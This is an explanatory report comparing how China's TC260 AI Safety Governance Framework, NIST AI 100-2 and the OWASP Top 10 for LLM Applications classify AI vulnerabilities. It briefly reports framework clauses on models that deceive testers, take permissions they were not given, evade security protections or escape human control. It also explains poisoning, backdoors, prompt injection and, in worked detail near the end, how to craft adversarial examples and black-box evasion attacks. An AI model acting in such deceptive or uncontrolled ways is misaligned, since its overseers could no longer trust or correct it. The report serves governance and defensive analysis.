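# Technical vulnerability categories in China's AI Safety Governance Framework, compared with NIST AI 100-2 and the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications

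## The three documents and what each one lists

The AI Safety Governance Framework sorts the risks of artificial intelligence into types and sets out measures against them. It comes from National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), China's standards body for that field. Version 1.0 came out in 2024 and version 2.0 in 2025. The current text is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (September 2026). Parts of the framework concern society at large, but a substantial part is technical. The technical part covers the ways attackers can fool a model, corrupt the data behind it, steal it or break into the computers that run it, and the ways a model can fail without an attacker.

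Two English-language documents cover many of the same technical issues under different names. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes NIST AI 100-2, a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Its 2025 edition (E2025) is *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025). The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, ranks the ten most critical security risks for software built on large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots. It released its newest ranking, the Top 10 for LLM Applications, on August 3 (OWASP, 2026).

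None of the three documents is binding law. Each is a different kind of document, which causes most of the difficulty in comparing them.

### How a model works, and where an attacker gets in

A spam filter's developers, for example, collect e-mails that people have labelled as spam or not spam and run a training algorithm over them. The model is a large set of numbers, called weights, that determine its answer for a given e-mail. The algorithm compares the model's guesses with the labels, computes a measure of error called the loss, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce it. When the filter does well enough on e-mails held back for testing, the developers deploy it on mail that nobody has labelled. Each e-mail that goes in is a query, and the model's answer is a prediction.

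An attacker can interfere with every step in that account. Someone who can slip e-mails into the training set can teach the filter to misclassify messages. This is poisoning, and Vassilev and colleagues trace the first such attacks to 2006, against software that wrote detection rules for computer worms, and 2008, against spam filters. Someone who supplies the training code or a ready-made file of weights can tamper with the model directly, for instance by planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off. Once the filter is running, a spammer who controls only his own message can reword it until the filter accepts it as legitimate. NIST calls this evasion, and the reworded message is an adversarial example. Because the filter's answers leak information, someone who can only send queries may, with enough answers, reconstruct some of the training e-mails or build a copy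 of the filter, which is called model extraction.

The spam filter is predictive AI, NIST's term for models that classify or forecast. A large language model is generative AI because it produces text. It goes through the same two stages on a far larger scale. Developers first train it on an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on smaller, more carefully chosen sets of examples. Fine-tuning teaches the model behaviors such as following instructions and declining dangerous requests.

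Language models differ from spam filters in how they are deployed. A company that builds a product on a language model usually writes a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the user does not see. It may add retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software looks up passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the model's input. It may also connect tools such as a web browser or a command line, which makes the model an agent. The model receives all this material as a single stream of tokens, the pieces into which software splits text. Respan (2026), a vendor of testing tools for AI agents, points out that nothing in the stream enforces a boundary between the operator's instructions, the user's message and a web page that a stranger wrote. Any document, page or tool result that ends up in the input therefore gives an attacker an entry point that a spam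 filter does not have.

### Framework 3.0: a catalogue of risks

TC260 drew up Framework 3.0 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, with help from professional bodies, research institutes and companies. The preface gives the purpose as building a practical consensus on how to prevent and govern AI risks, which reads as guidance. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and the title page translates it both ways, as "Safety" in the document's name and as part of "Cybersecurity" in the committee's name. The framework includes clauses on stolen weights and compromised software libraries, which a reader would hardly expect from the English title alone.

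TC260 describes the framework's core logic as risk classification, technical response and comprehensive governance, and the chapters follow that order. The framework classifies risks by looking at AI in three ways. As information technology, AI has inherent risks from defects in its models, algorithms, data and computing facilities. As a tool, it has application risks from error, abuse and malicious use by the people who apply it. As a science that imitates and extends human intelligence, it has derivative risks from its effects on social structures, the environment, culture and ethics, and from the possibility that it escapes human control.

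The chapter on technical countermeasures has one part for each of these families of risk. The governance chapter covers overall policy design, management rules, international consensus, and regulatory sandboxes, which allow trial and error with new technology under controlled conditions. Another chapter gives guidelines for four audiences: model developers, those who build and deploy applications, those who operate them, and those who use them. Three appendices cover risk grading, agent management, and the principles of trustworthy AI.

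The inherent risks matter most for a comparison with NIST and OWASP. They are listed in 17 lettered clauses under four headings: models, algorithms, data, and computing facilities with their operating environment. Some application risks are also technical, especially those of agents. The official file is bilingual, with the Chinese first, and the English wording of the clauses here is translated from the Chinese.

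### NIST AI 100-2: a taxonomy of attacks

E2025 has six authors, who come from NIST and its US AI Safety Institute, the UK AI Security Institute, Northeastern University and the technology company Cisco. It is written for people who design, develop, deploy, evaluate or govern AI systems. Its guidance is voluntary, and a footnote states that it should not be read as a legal standard or as a defence under any law. NIST intends to revise the document as attacks develop, so the identifiers below are those of the March 2025 edition.

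NIST AI 100-2 classifies each attack along five axes. The first two are the type of system, predictive or generative, and the stage of the life cycle at which the attack happens, divided mainly into training and deployment. The other three are the attacker's goals, access, and knowledge.

What he is after is the axis that organises the index. It has four values.

| Attacker's objective | What the attacker brings about | An attack of this kind |
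|---|---|---|
| Availability breakdown (NISTAML.01) | Other users lose timely and reliable access to the system | Energy-latency attack (NISTAML.014): inputs that make the model burn far more time or power than usual |
| Integrity violation (NISTAML.02) | The system performs badly at its intended task and produces what the attacker wants | Evasion (NISTAML.022) |
| Privacy compromise (NISTAML.03) | Restricted information leaks out, whether about the training data or about the model | Membership inference (NISTAML.033): finding out whether the training data contained a particular record |
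| Misuse enablement (NISTAML.04) | The attacker gets around protections that the developer added against harmful uses | Prompt injection (NISTAML.018) |

NIST AI 100-2 uses "privacy" more broadly than ordinary speech does, to include the theft of a company's model, which a conventional security taxonomy would put under confidentiality. Misuse enablement, which the index lists as "misuse violations", appears only in the generative AI part of the taxonomy. The fifth heading, supply-chain attacks (NISTAML.05), fits awkwardly with the others because it names a route into the system, not the attacker's goal.

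NIST AI 100-2 lists six attacker capabilities for predictive AI. An attacker may control some of the training data, the model's parameters, the inputs at deployment, or the source code, or may have only query access. The sixth, "label limit", is a restriction under which the attacker can add training examples but cannot choose their labels. The document also classifies attacks by the attacker's knowledge. In white-box attacks he knows everything about the system, in black-box attacks he knows little or nothing, and gray-box attacks fall in between. The white-box case is often unrealistic, but researchers study it because a defence that withstands a fully informed attacker should also withstand less informed ones.

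Backdoor poisoning shows how the axes combine. The attacker adds a pattern, such as a small sticker, to some training images and gives those images a false label. After deployment, the attacker puts the same sticker on a real object, and the model misclassifies the object. The objective is an integrity violation. The attack requires control of both the training data and the inputs at deployment, and NIST AI 100-2 notes that no other attacks in the literature require both.

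The same attack can serve several objectives, so the index's 36 lines contain only 23 distinct attack identifiers. Prompt injection has the same identifier under all four objectives, but model poisoning, in which the attacker alters the model itself, has three (NISTAML.011, .026 and .051), depending on the heading. Any mapping from another document to NIST's therefore has to give the identifier as well as the name.

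NIST AI 100-2 leaves out flaws that cause failures without an adversary, such as plain inaccuracy. It also leaves out attacks that resemble traditional cybersecurity attacks, including those on the platforms where AI systems run, because existing taxonomies cover them. It covers common classes of attack and does not claim to be complete; it reports more than 11,354 papers on the subject between 2021 and July 2024. For each class of attack, it describes mitigations and their weaknesses. It acknowledges that widely used machine-learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that cryptographers can sometimes give, and that many defences are used because they seem to work.

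### The OWASP list: a ranking

OWASP says hundreds of AI security experts developed the 2026 list for developers, software architects, security teams and the executives in charge of them. It has long described the list as an awareness document. The list has no legal force, though Respan notes that auditors and corporate buyers treat OWASP material as a baseline. In its September press release, OWASP (2026) reported more than 10,000 downloads in the first 48 hours.

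The ten entries appear below in order, with their numbers in the 2025 list. The descriptions follow Respan and *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a review of the new edition by another security vendor, Invicti.

| 2026 entry | Number in 2025 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| LLM01 Prompt Injection | LLM01 | Input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, including instructions hidden in images or audio |
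| LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure | LLM02 | Confidential data reaching an unauthorised channel, with logs and tool calls among the channels |
| LLM03 Excessive Agency | LLM06 | Damaging actions that become possible through too many functions, too many permissions or too much autonomy |
| LLM04 Supply Chain | LLM03 | Compromised data, base models, add-on weights or platforms, and model files that differ from their description |
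| LLM05 Data and Model Poisoning | LLM04 | Corruption of data or weights, including fine-tuning that strips out safety behaviour |
| LLM06 Unbounded Consumption | LLM10 | Uncontrolled use of the model, leading to outages, runaway bills or a copy of the model in someone else's hands |
| LLM07 Misinformation | LLM09 | False or unsupported output that is credible enough to influence a decision or an automated action |
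| LLM08 Hidden Context Exposure | LLM07, as System Prompt Leakage | Extraction of the system prompt, tool descriptions and other material that the user is not meant to see |
| LLM09 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | LLM08 | Flaws in the numerical search by similarity that selects documents for RAG and for a model's memory |
| LLM10 Improper Output Handling | LLM05 | Passing model output to other software without checking it |

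Only the top two entries kept their places. Unbounded Consumption rose furthest, by four places. Excessive Agency rose three, which Invicti mistakenly calls the biggest climb on the list. Improper Output Handling fell furthest, by five, even though its scope grew. The project's leaders resisted adding categories and put newer problems into existing entries. Hidden instructions in images, for example, went into Prompt Injection. They also distinguished more firmly between a model used as a component of an application, which this list covers, and a model that acts on its own, for which OWASP keeps a separate list.

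Earlier editions of the OWASP list were based on a vote among practitioners. For 2026, the project combined the vote with incident data. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that the data covered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and that automated classifiers found 6,639 of them detailed enough to sort. In its own announcements, OWASP says only "thousands". Invicti and Respan both report that the vote counted for three-quarters of the weight and the incidents for one-quarter. Respan says the project did not want one year of imperfect data to overturn the consensus.

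The vote and the incident data disagreed sharply on two entries. Prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten on incident counts alone. Invicti reports that OWASP attributes this to a "defense effect", in which security teams fight prompt injection so hard that few clean cases reach a public database. Misinformation ranked near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record, and it moved up two places.

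Defences may well explain the low count for prompt injection, but the count cannot establish that they do. It would also be low if practitioners overrated the threat, or if databases designed for software flaws recorded it poorly. Invicti goes further and takes the low count as a sign that defences are working, which does not follow. It is also somewhat inconsistent to explain the data away for prompt injection but rely on them for misinformation, which one would expect to be common in a database of AI harms. The list is still a useful description of what can go wrong, but a high rank mostly reflects what experts worry about. For a comparison with the Chinese clauses, an entry's scope matters much more than its rank.

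### Why the documents do not line up, and who has tried

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework is meant to catalogue what can go wrong with AI, whatever the cause. NIST AI 100-2 classifies attacks on machine-learning systems. The OWASP Top 10 lists the risks that developers of LLM applications should worry about first. A problem can therefore appear in one document and not another for reasons unrelated to its importance.

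Hallucination, a model's tendency to state falsehoods or invent things, is the first inherent risk listed in Framework 3.0 (clause 2.1.1(a)). OWASP covers it under LLM07:2026. NIST AI 100-2 leaves it out because its taxonomy covers attacks, and a model can hallucinate without being attacked. A photograph altered to fool an image classifier has its own identifier in NIST's index and falls under clause 2.1.1(c) of the Framework, but OWASP leaves it out because an image classifier is not a language-model application. OWASP's list is also limited to ten entries, so a risk within its scope may be missing only because it ranked lower.

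The documents also differ in how broad their categories are, so the categories cannot be matched one to one. Clause 2.1.1(c) of China's framework covers adversarial examples, malicious instructions in the input, weight tampering and backdoor planting in two sentences. NIST divides the same material among at least four identifiers, and OWASP divides it between two entries, LLM01:2026 and LLM05:2026.

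OWASP's numbers are ranks that change with each edition, so a citation without a year is ambiguous. LLM06, for example, was Excessive Agency in 2025 and is now Unbounded Consumption.

OWASP has mapped its list to other frameworks. Invicti names nine that appear in the appendix to the 2026 edition. Two are NIST documents about how an organisation manages risk, the AI Risk Management Framework and its generative AI profile (NIST AI 600-1). The nine do not include the attack taxonomy (NIST AI 100-2) or the Chinese Framework. OWASP's larger *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) links 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including the EU's AI Act and standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Guilherme Junior's *GenAI Security Crosswalk* describes an earlier version, which covered 20 frameworks but neither NIST AI 100-2 nor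 the Chinese Framework. The frameworks added since then could include one of them.

NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* is a public collection of mappings to the AI Risk Management Framework. It has entries for ISO standards and for guidelines from Singapore, South Korea and Japan, but none for a Chinese document. NIST says that a listing does not imply endorsement.

None of the mappings in these four places connects TC260's Framework to NIST AI 100-2 or the OWASP list. The correspondences in the following sections are original readings of the clauses, and TC260, NIST and OWASP have not approved them. They use three ratings. A match means the Chinese clause and the NIST or OWASP category describe the same attack or failure at roughly the same breadth. A partial match means the two overlap but one covers something the other doesn't, as with clause 2.1.1(c) and any single NIST identifier. No counterpart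 means the other document has no category for the problem, usually because of one of the differences in scope described above.

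## How the Chinese framework sorts technical risks, from version 1.0 to 3.0

TC260 has rewritten its list of risks twice in two years. It moved several technical clauses to different headings, and it seems to have removed one whole branch from the inherent risks and later restored it. Because of these changes, a clause number is of little use without the version it comes from.

### The tree in version 1.0

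TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) has only two of the current version's three classes, inherent and application risks. The inherent class has three branches and 13 lettered clauses:

- Models and algorithms (3.1.1): (a) explainability, (b) bias and discrimination, (c) robustness, (d) stealing and tampering, (e) unreliable output, (f) adversarial attack.
- Data (3.1.2): (a) illegal collection and use, (b) improper content and poisoning, (c) unregulated annotation, (d) leakage.
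- AI systems (3.1.3): (a) defects and backdoors, (b) computing infrastructure, (c) supply chain.

Explainability means people can trace why a model gave a particular output. Robustness means the model keeps working under unusual or hostile conditions. Annotation is the labelling of training data.

TC260 sorted the application risks in version 1.0 by where the harm occurs: in cyberspace, in the real world, in people's thinking or in ethics. Most of these risks have little to do with technical vulnerabilities, but two are relevant. Clause 3.2.1(e) covers flaws that pass from a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) to the models other developers build on it. Clause 3.2.4(c), the last item in the classification, covers AI that might one day acquire outside resources, copy itself and try to seize control from humans.

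### The inherent risks in version 3.0

TC260 now has four inherent branches, because it split models from algorithms.

The model branch (2.1.1) begins with hallucination (a). Clause (b) covers unreliable safety mechanisms, with separate concerns for closed and open models. The vendor of a closed model designs its safeguards alone, and outsiders can hardly audit them. Anyone who downloads an open model's weights can remove or weaken its safeguards, and nobody can push a repair to every copy. Clause (c) covers a broad range of injection attacks, from adversarial examples to planted backdoors. Clause (d) covers unexpected behaviour, such as a model taking permissions it wasn't given or deceiving the people testing it.

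The algorithm branch (2.1.2) consists of explainability, bias and robustness, the first three clauses of 1.0 in the same order. It overlaps with the model branch. An adversarial example works because a model lacks robustness, and clause 2.1.2(c) lists malicious interference as one cause of robustness failures. An adversarially altered photograph therefore fits 2.1.1(c) as an attack and 2.1.2(c) as a robustness failure.

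The data branch (2.1.3) has grown from four clauses to seven:

- (a) improper content in training data
- (b) training data of unclear origin
- (c) poor annotation
- (d) poisoning, which now extends to the documents, web pages and stored memories that a model reads after deployment
- (e) irregular data processing, including leaks of information that the model absorbed in training
- (f) inaccurate statements about individuals
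- (g) synthetic data, which software generates and which can degrade the models that developers train on it

The last branch (2.1.4) covers computing facilities and their operating environment. Clause (a) covers chips, scheduling platforms and the networks that link computing sites. Clause (b) covers software components, now including the skills and plug-ins that agents call. Clause (c) covers the risk that foreign governments cut off chips, software, tools or services.

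The South Korean news site OhmyNews calls clause 2.1.4(c) the most notable because it classifies export controls as an inherent risk of AI. The classification is strange, since an export ban is a government decision and not a technical defect, but TC260 had already classified the risk this way in 2024. In practice, "inherent" also covers risks to what AI developers depend on, whether or not the technology is at fault.

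### Where each clause went

The official texts show where a risk is placed in versions 1.0 and 3.0, but the evidence for 2.0 is second-hand. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025), a short account in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, lists bias, robustness and adversarial attacks as technical issues, and poisoning and privacy leakage as data risks. It puts "vulnerabilities" under application security.

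Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* also puts flaws in chips and software under application risks, but it wrongly attributes that arrangement to version 1.0. Version 1.0 lists those flaws under inherent risks, and it has no derivative class, although Geopolitechs says it does. The description fits 2.0 much better. If 2.0 is the version it describes, the article is a second source showing that system risks moved from inherent to application risks in 2025.

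Sheehan and Singer (2025) count nearly thirty risks in version 2.0, including defects that spread from open base models. They wrote their analysis, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank.

In the table, a dash in the middle column means that none of these three accounts names the risk.

| Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025), from outside accounts | Version 3.0 (2026) | Change from 1.0 to 3.0 |
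|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1.1(a) Explainability | Inherent | 2.1.2(a) | Kept |
| 3.1.1(b) Bias | Inherent | 2.1.2(b) | Kept |
| 3.1.1(c) Robustness | Inherent | 2.1.2(c) | Kept |
| 3.1.1(d) Stealing and tampering | — | 2.1.1(c) for tampering and backdoors; 2.1.4(a) for stolen weights | Split |
| 3.1.1(e) Unreliable output | Named as hallucination, class unclear | 2.1.1(a) | Renamed |
| 3.1.1(f) Adversarial attack | Inherent | 2.1.1(c) | Merged into injection attacks |
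| 3.1.2(a) Illegal collection and use | — | 2.1.3(e), partly 2.1.3(b) | Merged with leakage |
| 3.1.2(b) Improper content and poisoning | Inherent (poisoning) | 2.1.3(a) and 2.1.3(d) | Split |
| 3.1.2(c) Annotation | — | 2.1.3(c) | Kept |
| 3.1.2(d) Leakage | Inherent | 2.1.3(e) | Merged with illegal collection |
| 3.1.3(a) Defects and backdoors | Application | 2.1.4(b) | Renamed; apparently moved out and back |
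| 3.1.3(b) Computing infrastructure | Application (chips) | 2.1.4(a) | Broadened; apparently moved out and back |
| 3.1.3(c) Supply chain | — | 2.1.4(c) | Kept |
| 3.2.1(e) Flaws passed on by model reuse (application) | Named, class unclear | Nearest inherent clause: 2.1.1(b) | Partly moved to inherent |
| 3.2.4(c) Uncontrollable AI (application) | Derivative | 2.1.1(d) for the behaviour; derivative class for loss of control | Divided between two classes |
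| No separate clause; 3.2.1(a) mentions weak security mechanisms | — | 2.1.1(b) Unreliable safety mechanisms | New as an inherent risk |
| No clause | — | 2.1.3(f) Inaccurate personal information; 2.1.3(g) Synthetic data | New |
| No separate entry | — | 2.2.1 Agents; 2.2.2 Embodied AI | New headings under application |

All 13 clauses on inherent risks in version 1.0 survive at least partly among the 17 in version 3.0. The clause on "stealing and tampering" lost the most content when it was split. In 1.0 it covered attacks that recover a model's parameters, structure and functions, and it named the loss of intellectual property and business secrets. The inherent-risk clauses in 3.0 mention stolen weights only as a result of flaws in computing infrastructure, so they leave out rivals who copy a model by sending it queries, which doesn't require such a flaw.

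No source explains why system risks moved. One can argue for either placement, since a faulty software library is a technical defect but does no harm until someone runs it in a product. The drafting teams also differed. China's computer emergency response centre organised the drafting of 2.0, according to the announcement that Geopolitechs translates. For 3.0, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the notice carried by the state news agency Xinhua, names the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a technical centre of the Cyberspace Administration. The new team may have preferred the older arrangement, but that is a guess.

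### Derivative risks, agents and embodied AI

Version 2.0 added the third class. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a notice from a European project that follows Chinese standards, gives job losses and pressure on energy supplies as examples. The official English table of contents of version 3.0 uses two names for this class, "secondary" risks in the chapter on classification and "derivative" risks in the chapter on countermeasures, although the Chinese term is the same.

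Very little in this class is a technical vulnerability. The exception is loss of control, which version 1.0 listed under ethics as a remote possibility. In version 3.0, TC260 still counts AI's possible escape from human control as a derivative risk, but it lists some of the behaviour that could lead to it, such as getting around security protections, as a model defect in clause 2.1.1(d). This division is sensible because testers can look for the behaviour in a particular model today, whereas the loss of control over AI in general is a forecast about society.

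Version 3.0 also gives agents and embodied AI their own entries under application risks. Embodied AI means AI with a physical body, such as a robot or a self-driving vehicle. The agent entry (2.2.1) has four clauses: identity and permissions, reasoning and planning, tool calls, and memory. The embodied entry (2.2.2) also has four: perception, physical action, interaction with people, and coordination within groups of machines.

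Wen Yuheng, an associate professor of AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, explained the change in a television interview, 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). He said that earlier technology mostly projected the physical world into cyberspace, whereas an agent's actions in cyberspace now affect the physical world. He places the shift from models that answer questions to agents that carry out tasks at the end of 2025.

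TC260 used to sort application risks by where the harm occurs, but the two new headings sort them by type of system, so some attacks now appear twice. Clause 2.1.3(d) lists tampering with an agent's memory as an inherent risk, and 2.2.1(d) lists polluted memory as an application risk. Flawed plug-ins fall under 2.1.4(b), and poisoned tools under 2.2.1(c). An adversarial example aimed at a robot's camera fits both 2.1.1(c) and 2.2.2(a). Anyone mapping these attacks to NIST or OWASP needs to cite both Chinese clauses, because citing only one would make the mapping look more exact than it is.

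Another application heading, 2.2.3, covers AI's impact on cybersecurity. It mostly concerns criminals using AI to attack more easily, and defences that lag behind. Its clause on agents that attack computer systems on their own is closer to a technical failure and overlaps with 2.1.1(d).

### How outside readers took the changes

Each version of the framework is more detailed than the one before, and commentators tend to describe the latest as the practical one. Geopolitechs called 1.0 a declaration and 2.0 an instruction manual. A year later, OhmyNews compared 1.0 to a map, 2.0 to the map's legend and 3.0 to a manual. Both descriptions are partly right, but the risk clauses of 3.0 are still a sentence or two each, so an engineer could not build a test from them alone.

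Sheehan and Singer see three main substantive advances in version 2.0: more on open models, more on jobs and other social effects, and more on catastrophic risks such as help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They call it the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models. That claim is fair if it stresses "open-weight", but clause 3.2.1(e) of version 1.0 already covered the mechanism they highlight, in which a defect spreads from a base model to models built on it. Version 2.0 added that open release spreads such defects more widely and gives criminals a base for malicious models.

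They find the proposed remedy "unsatisfying" because TC260 asks for little more than stronger assessment of whether flaws are spreading. They also doubt that the government gives all the listed risks equal weight. So far, the desire to control politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI rules, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns. The fact that the Framework lists a technical flaw is therefore poor evidence that a regulator will act on it.

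Sheehan and Singer judge that the Framework's main audience is Chinese standards bodies, ministries and companies, despite its official English translation. They expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does. Within four months of releasing version 1.0, TC260 had drafted a plan of the standards needed to implement it, which lends some support to that expectation.

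### Five grades, attached to applications

Sheehan and Singer also highlight the grading scheme, which TC260 introduced in 2.0 and keeps in Appendix 1 of version 3.0. A second report by the state broadcaster, 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), lists a closer fit between risk grades and safety measures among the main changes in the new version. Under TC260's governance principles, an application's grade depends on the scenario in which people use it, its level of intelligence, and the scale of its use. Developers and operators are supposed to match their safety measures to that grade.

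SESEC lists the five risk grades in version 2.0 as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. OhmyNews reports that version 3.0 also has five levels, and that detailed rules for each industry will follow. Sheehan and Singer write that TC260 likewise called on each sector's regulators to adapt the 2.0 scheme.

Scenario and scale are facts about a deployment. Level of intelligence depends partly on the model and partly on how much the deployer lets it do on its own. None of the three describes a type of vulnerability.

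Suppose, for example, that two organisations build on the same language model, which sometimes follows instructions hidden in a document, a weakness under clause 2.1.1(c). One, a small museum, uses the model to draft replies to visitors' e-mails, and an employee reads every draft before sending it. The other, a chain of 200 hospitals, uses it as an agent that reads referral letters and reorders the surgery waiting list without human approval.

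The museum's scenario is harmless, its tool only writes drafts, and its scale is tiny. A hidden instruction in an e-mail produces a silly draft, which the employee deletes. The hospitals score high on all three factors, and a hidden instruction in a referral letter could push a sick patient down the list. A grader would probably rate the museum's application as low risk and the hospitals' as major risk, although both have the same weakness.

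Suppose the museum then lets its tool pay refunds without approval. The tool's grade may rise because it acts more independently, even though the model is no weaker than before. If the model's developer instead repaired the weakness, none of the three factors would change.

That last result looks like a defect in the scheme, and TC260's draft standard partly corrects it. Ten days after releasing 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write the standard, and it published a draft on 15 July 2026. China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification* describes two steps. The assessor first classifies an application by its scenario, its task (generating content, supporting decisions or controlling something autonomously) and its intelligence. The assessor then grades it by the likelihood and severity of harm, and the overall grade is the strictest level that applies.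 A repair makes harm less likely, so under the draft it could lower the hospitals' grade. The draft does not classify applications by scale, though scale would presumably count towards severity.

Standards of this type are normally voluntary, but China Briefing notes that regulators use them as benchmarks when enforcing binding laws. Wen expects regulators to use the Framework itself the same way.

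OWASP ranks types of risk across all applications of language models, so prompt injection is LLM01:2026 for both the museum and the hospitals. NIST AI 100-2 gives the attack an identifier but does not rank it. A Chinese grade therefore has no equivalent in either document, and "extremely serious" does not correspond to the top of the OWASP list.

Some Chinese research also grades types of risk. In *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究*, 贾, 张 and colleagues (2025) start from the same split between inherent and application risks. They analyse real incidents, score them with an adapted version of DREAD, a method from software security, and grade the main types of risk as high, medium or low. These grades help a developer decide which weakness to study first, which is also the purpose of the OWASP list.

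Grading risks by application suits a regulator better, because it has to decide whom to supervise. Writing about robots in Mondaq's *汉坤具身智能数据合规与治理系列（四）*, the law firm Han Kun points out that one model may be used in a home, a hospital and a factory, and that the same misidentification has different consequences in each.

### Is a flaw in a reused base model inherent?

Suppose a developer publishes a base model that contains a backdoor, and a bank fine-tunes it into a customer-service assistant without noticing the backdoor. Version 1.0 classifies the backdoor itself as an inherent risk (3.1.1(d)) and its spread to the bank's assistant as an application risk (3.2.1(e)).

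Under the definitions in version 3.0, the bank's problem fits better as an "inherent" risk. TC260 defines application risks as misuse, abuse and malicious use, and the bank did none of these unless its failure to test counts as misuse. But TC260 does not apply this definition consistently. Clause 2.2.1(b) lists limits in the design of an agent's reasoning under application risks, although these are clearly technical weaknesses.

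The individual clauses are more helpful. Clause 2.1.1(c) covers the planted backdoor, and 2.1.1(b) covers one reason it may survive in an open model, which is that nobody can repair every copy. Neither clause describes how one model inherits a backdoor from another. The components in 2.1.4(b) include frameworks, libraries and plug-ins but not ready-made models, and the supply-chain clause covers interrupted supply but not defective supplies.

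Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）* explains that the rules on agents issued by China's Cyberspace Administration and other departments in May 2026 sort risks into inherent, supply-chain and application-derived ones. The bank's problem would fit easily in the supply-chain group, so it wouldn't have to be classed as a flaw in either the technology or its use. OWASP and NIST also avoid that choice with their supply-chain headings, LLM04:2026 and NISTAML.05, which identify the route by which a flaw arrives.

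Within TC260's two classes, it is most workable to treat the flaw as an inherent risk and its spread as an application risk, as version 1.0 implies. This division also matches who can act on each risk. Only the base model's developer can keep the backdoor out of the original release, and only the bank can decide how thoroughly to test the model and how much access to customers' accounts to give it. The decision about access affects the assistant's grade even if nobody ever finds the backdoor.

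## Wrong outputs, with and without an attacker

A car's camera can misread a stop sign because someone has put stickers on it or because snow covers half of it. The Framework lists both kinds of failure among AI's risks, along with bias, hallucination and the difficulty of explaining what a model did. NIST AI 100-2 covers deliberate attacks like the stickers, but not accidental causes like the snow. The OWASP LLM list covers neither, but it has an entry for false statements by language models.

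### How an adversarial example works

A model receives its input as a list of numbers, called features. In a photograph, each feature might be the brightness of one pixel. Developers who train a model adjust its weights to make the loss small. An attacker who wants a wrong answer leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input to make the loss large. If x is the original input and y is its correct label, the attacker looks for the change d that solves this problem:

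maximise L(x + d, y), subject to ‖d‖ ≤ e

Here L is the loss, ‖d‖ is the size of the change, and e is the largest size the attacker allows. If e is small enough, a person looking at the altered photograph sees nothing wrong.

A simple classifier might multiply each of 1,000 features by a weight of either +0.5 or −0.5, add the results, and output "stop sign" if the total is positive. Suppose a photograph scores +2 and an attacker can change each feature by 0.01. The attacker lowers the features with positive weights and raises those with negative weights. Each change subtracts 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 from the score, so 1,000 changes subtract 5 and the score falls from +2 to −3.

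The attack works because all the tiny changes push the score in the same direction. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by only about 0.16 (0.005 times the square root of 1,000), which is too little to change the classifier's answer. But an attacker could flip the answer with changes of 0.0041 per feature, less than half the size used here.

Over a small range of inputs, a deep neural network behaves roughly like a simple weighted sum. The attacker computes the gradient, which measures how fast the loss rises as each feature changes. Vassilev and colleagues describe how Goodfellow and colleagues used this to develop the Fast Gradient Sign Method, which computes the gradient once and moves every feature in the direction that raises the loss. On the classifier above, it would produce exactly the attack described. A stronger method, Projected Gradient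 Descent, takes many smaller steps and pulls the input back inside the bound after each one. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer, such as "speed limit", can instead minimise the loss for that label.

The example bounds the change to any one feature, but an attacker might instead limit the number of features he changes and alter those heavily. Changing ten features by 0.5 each would take 2.5 off the score, which also flips the answer. In a physical version of this, Eykholt and colleagues fooled a road-sign classifier with a few black and white stickers. Sharif and colleagues printed eyeglass frames that made a face recognition system miss the wearer or take him for someone else.

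Other kinds of data have their own constraints. Carlini and Wagner altered speech recordings so that they sounded almost unchanged but a model transcribed them as any text the researchers chose. An attacker disguising malware cannot alter its features freely, because it still has to work. Text is harder still, because a word cannot be changed by a tiny amount the way a number can.

### What the attacker needs to know

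Computing the gradient requires white-box access to the model, but an attacker who can only send queries can estimate it. If the model returns a confidence score, the attacker can change the input slightly and use the change in score to work out which direction helps. If it returns only a label, the attacker can start with an input that the model already gets wrong and move it step by step towards the original, keeping only the steps that preserve the wrong label. NIST AI 100-2 reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Hiding the confidence scores therefore makes an attack harder but doesn't prevent it. NIST gives black-box evasion its own identifier, NISTAML.025, in addition to the general one for evasion, NISTAML.022.

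An attacker may need few or no queries to the target. He can train a substitute model, build a white-box attack against it, and send the result to the real system. Such attacks often transfer because models trained for the same task tend to learn similar boundaries between classes. Researchers used a substitute model to help evade the e-mail protection of Proofpoint, a security company. Keeping the weights secret is useful, but it is a weak defence against evasion.

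Known criminal attacks are much cruder. ID.me, a face recognition service that US state agencies used for benefit claims, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks or showed deepfakes or pictures of other people. Federal prosecutors later said a man had used wigs to get fake driver's licences past the same service's checks, as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

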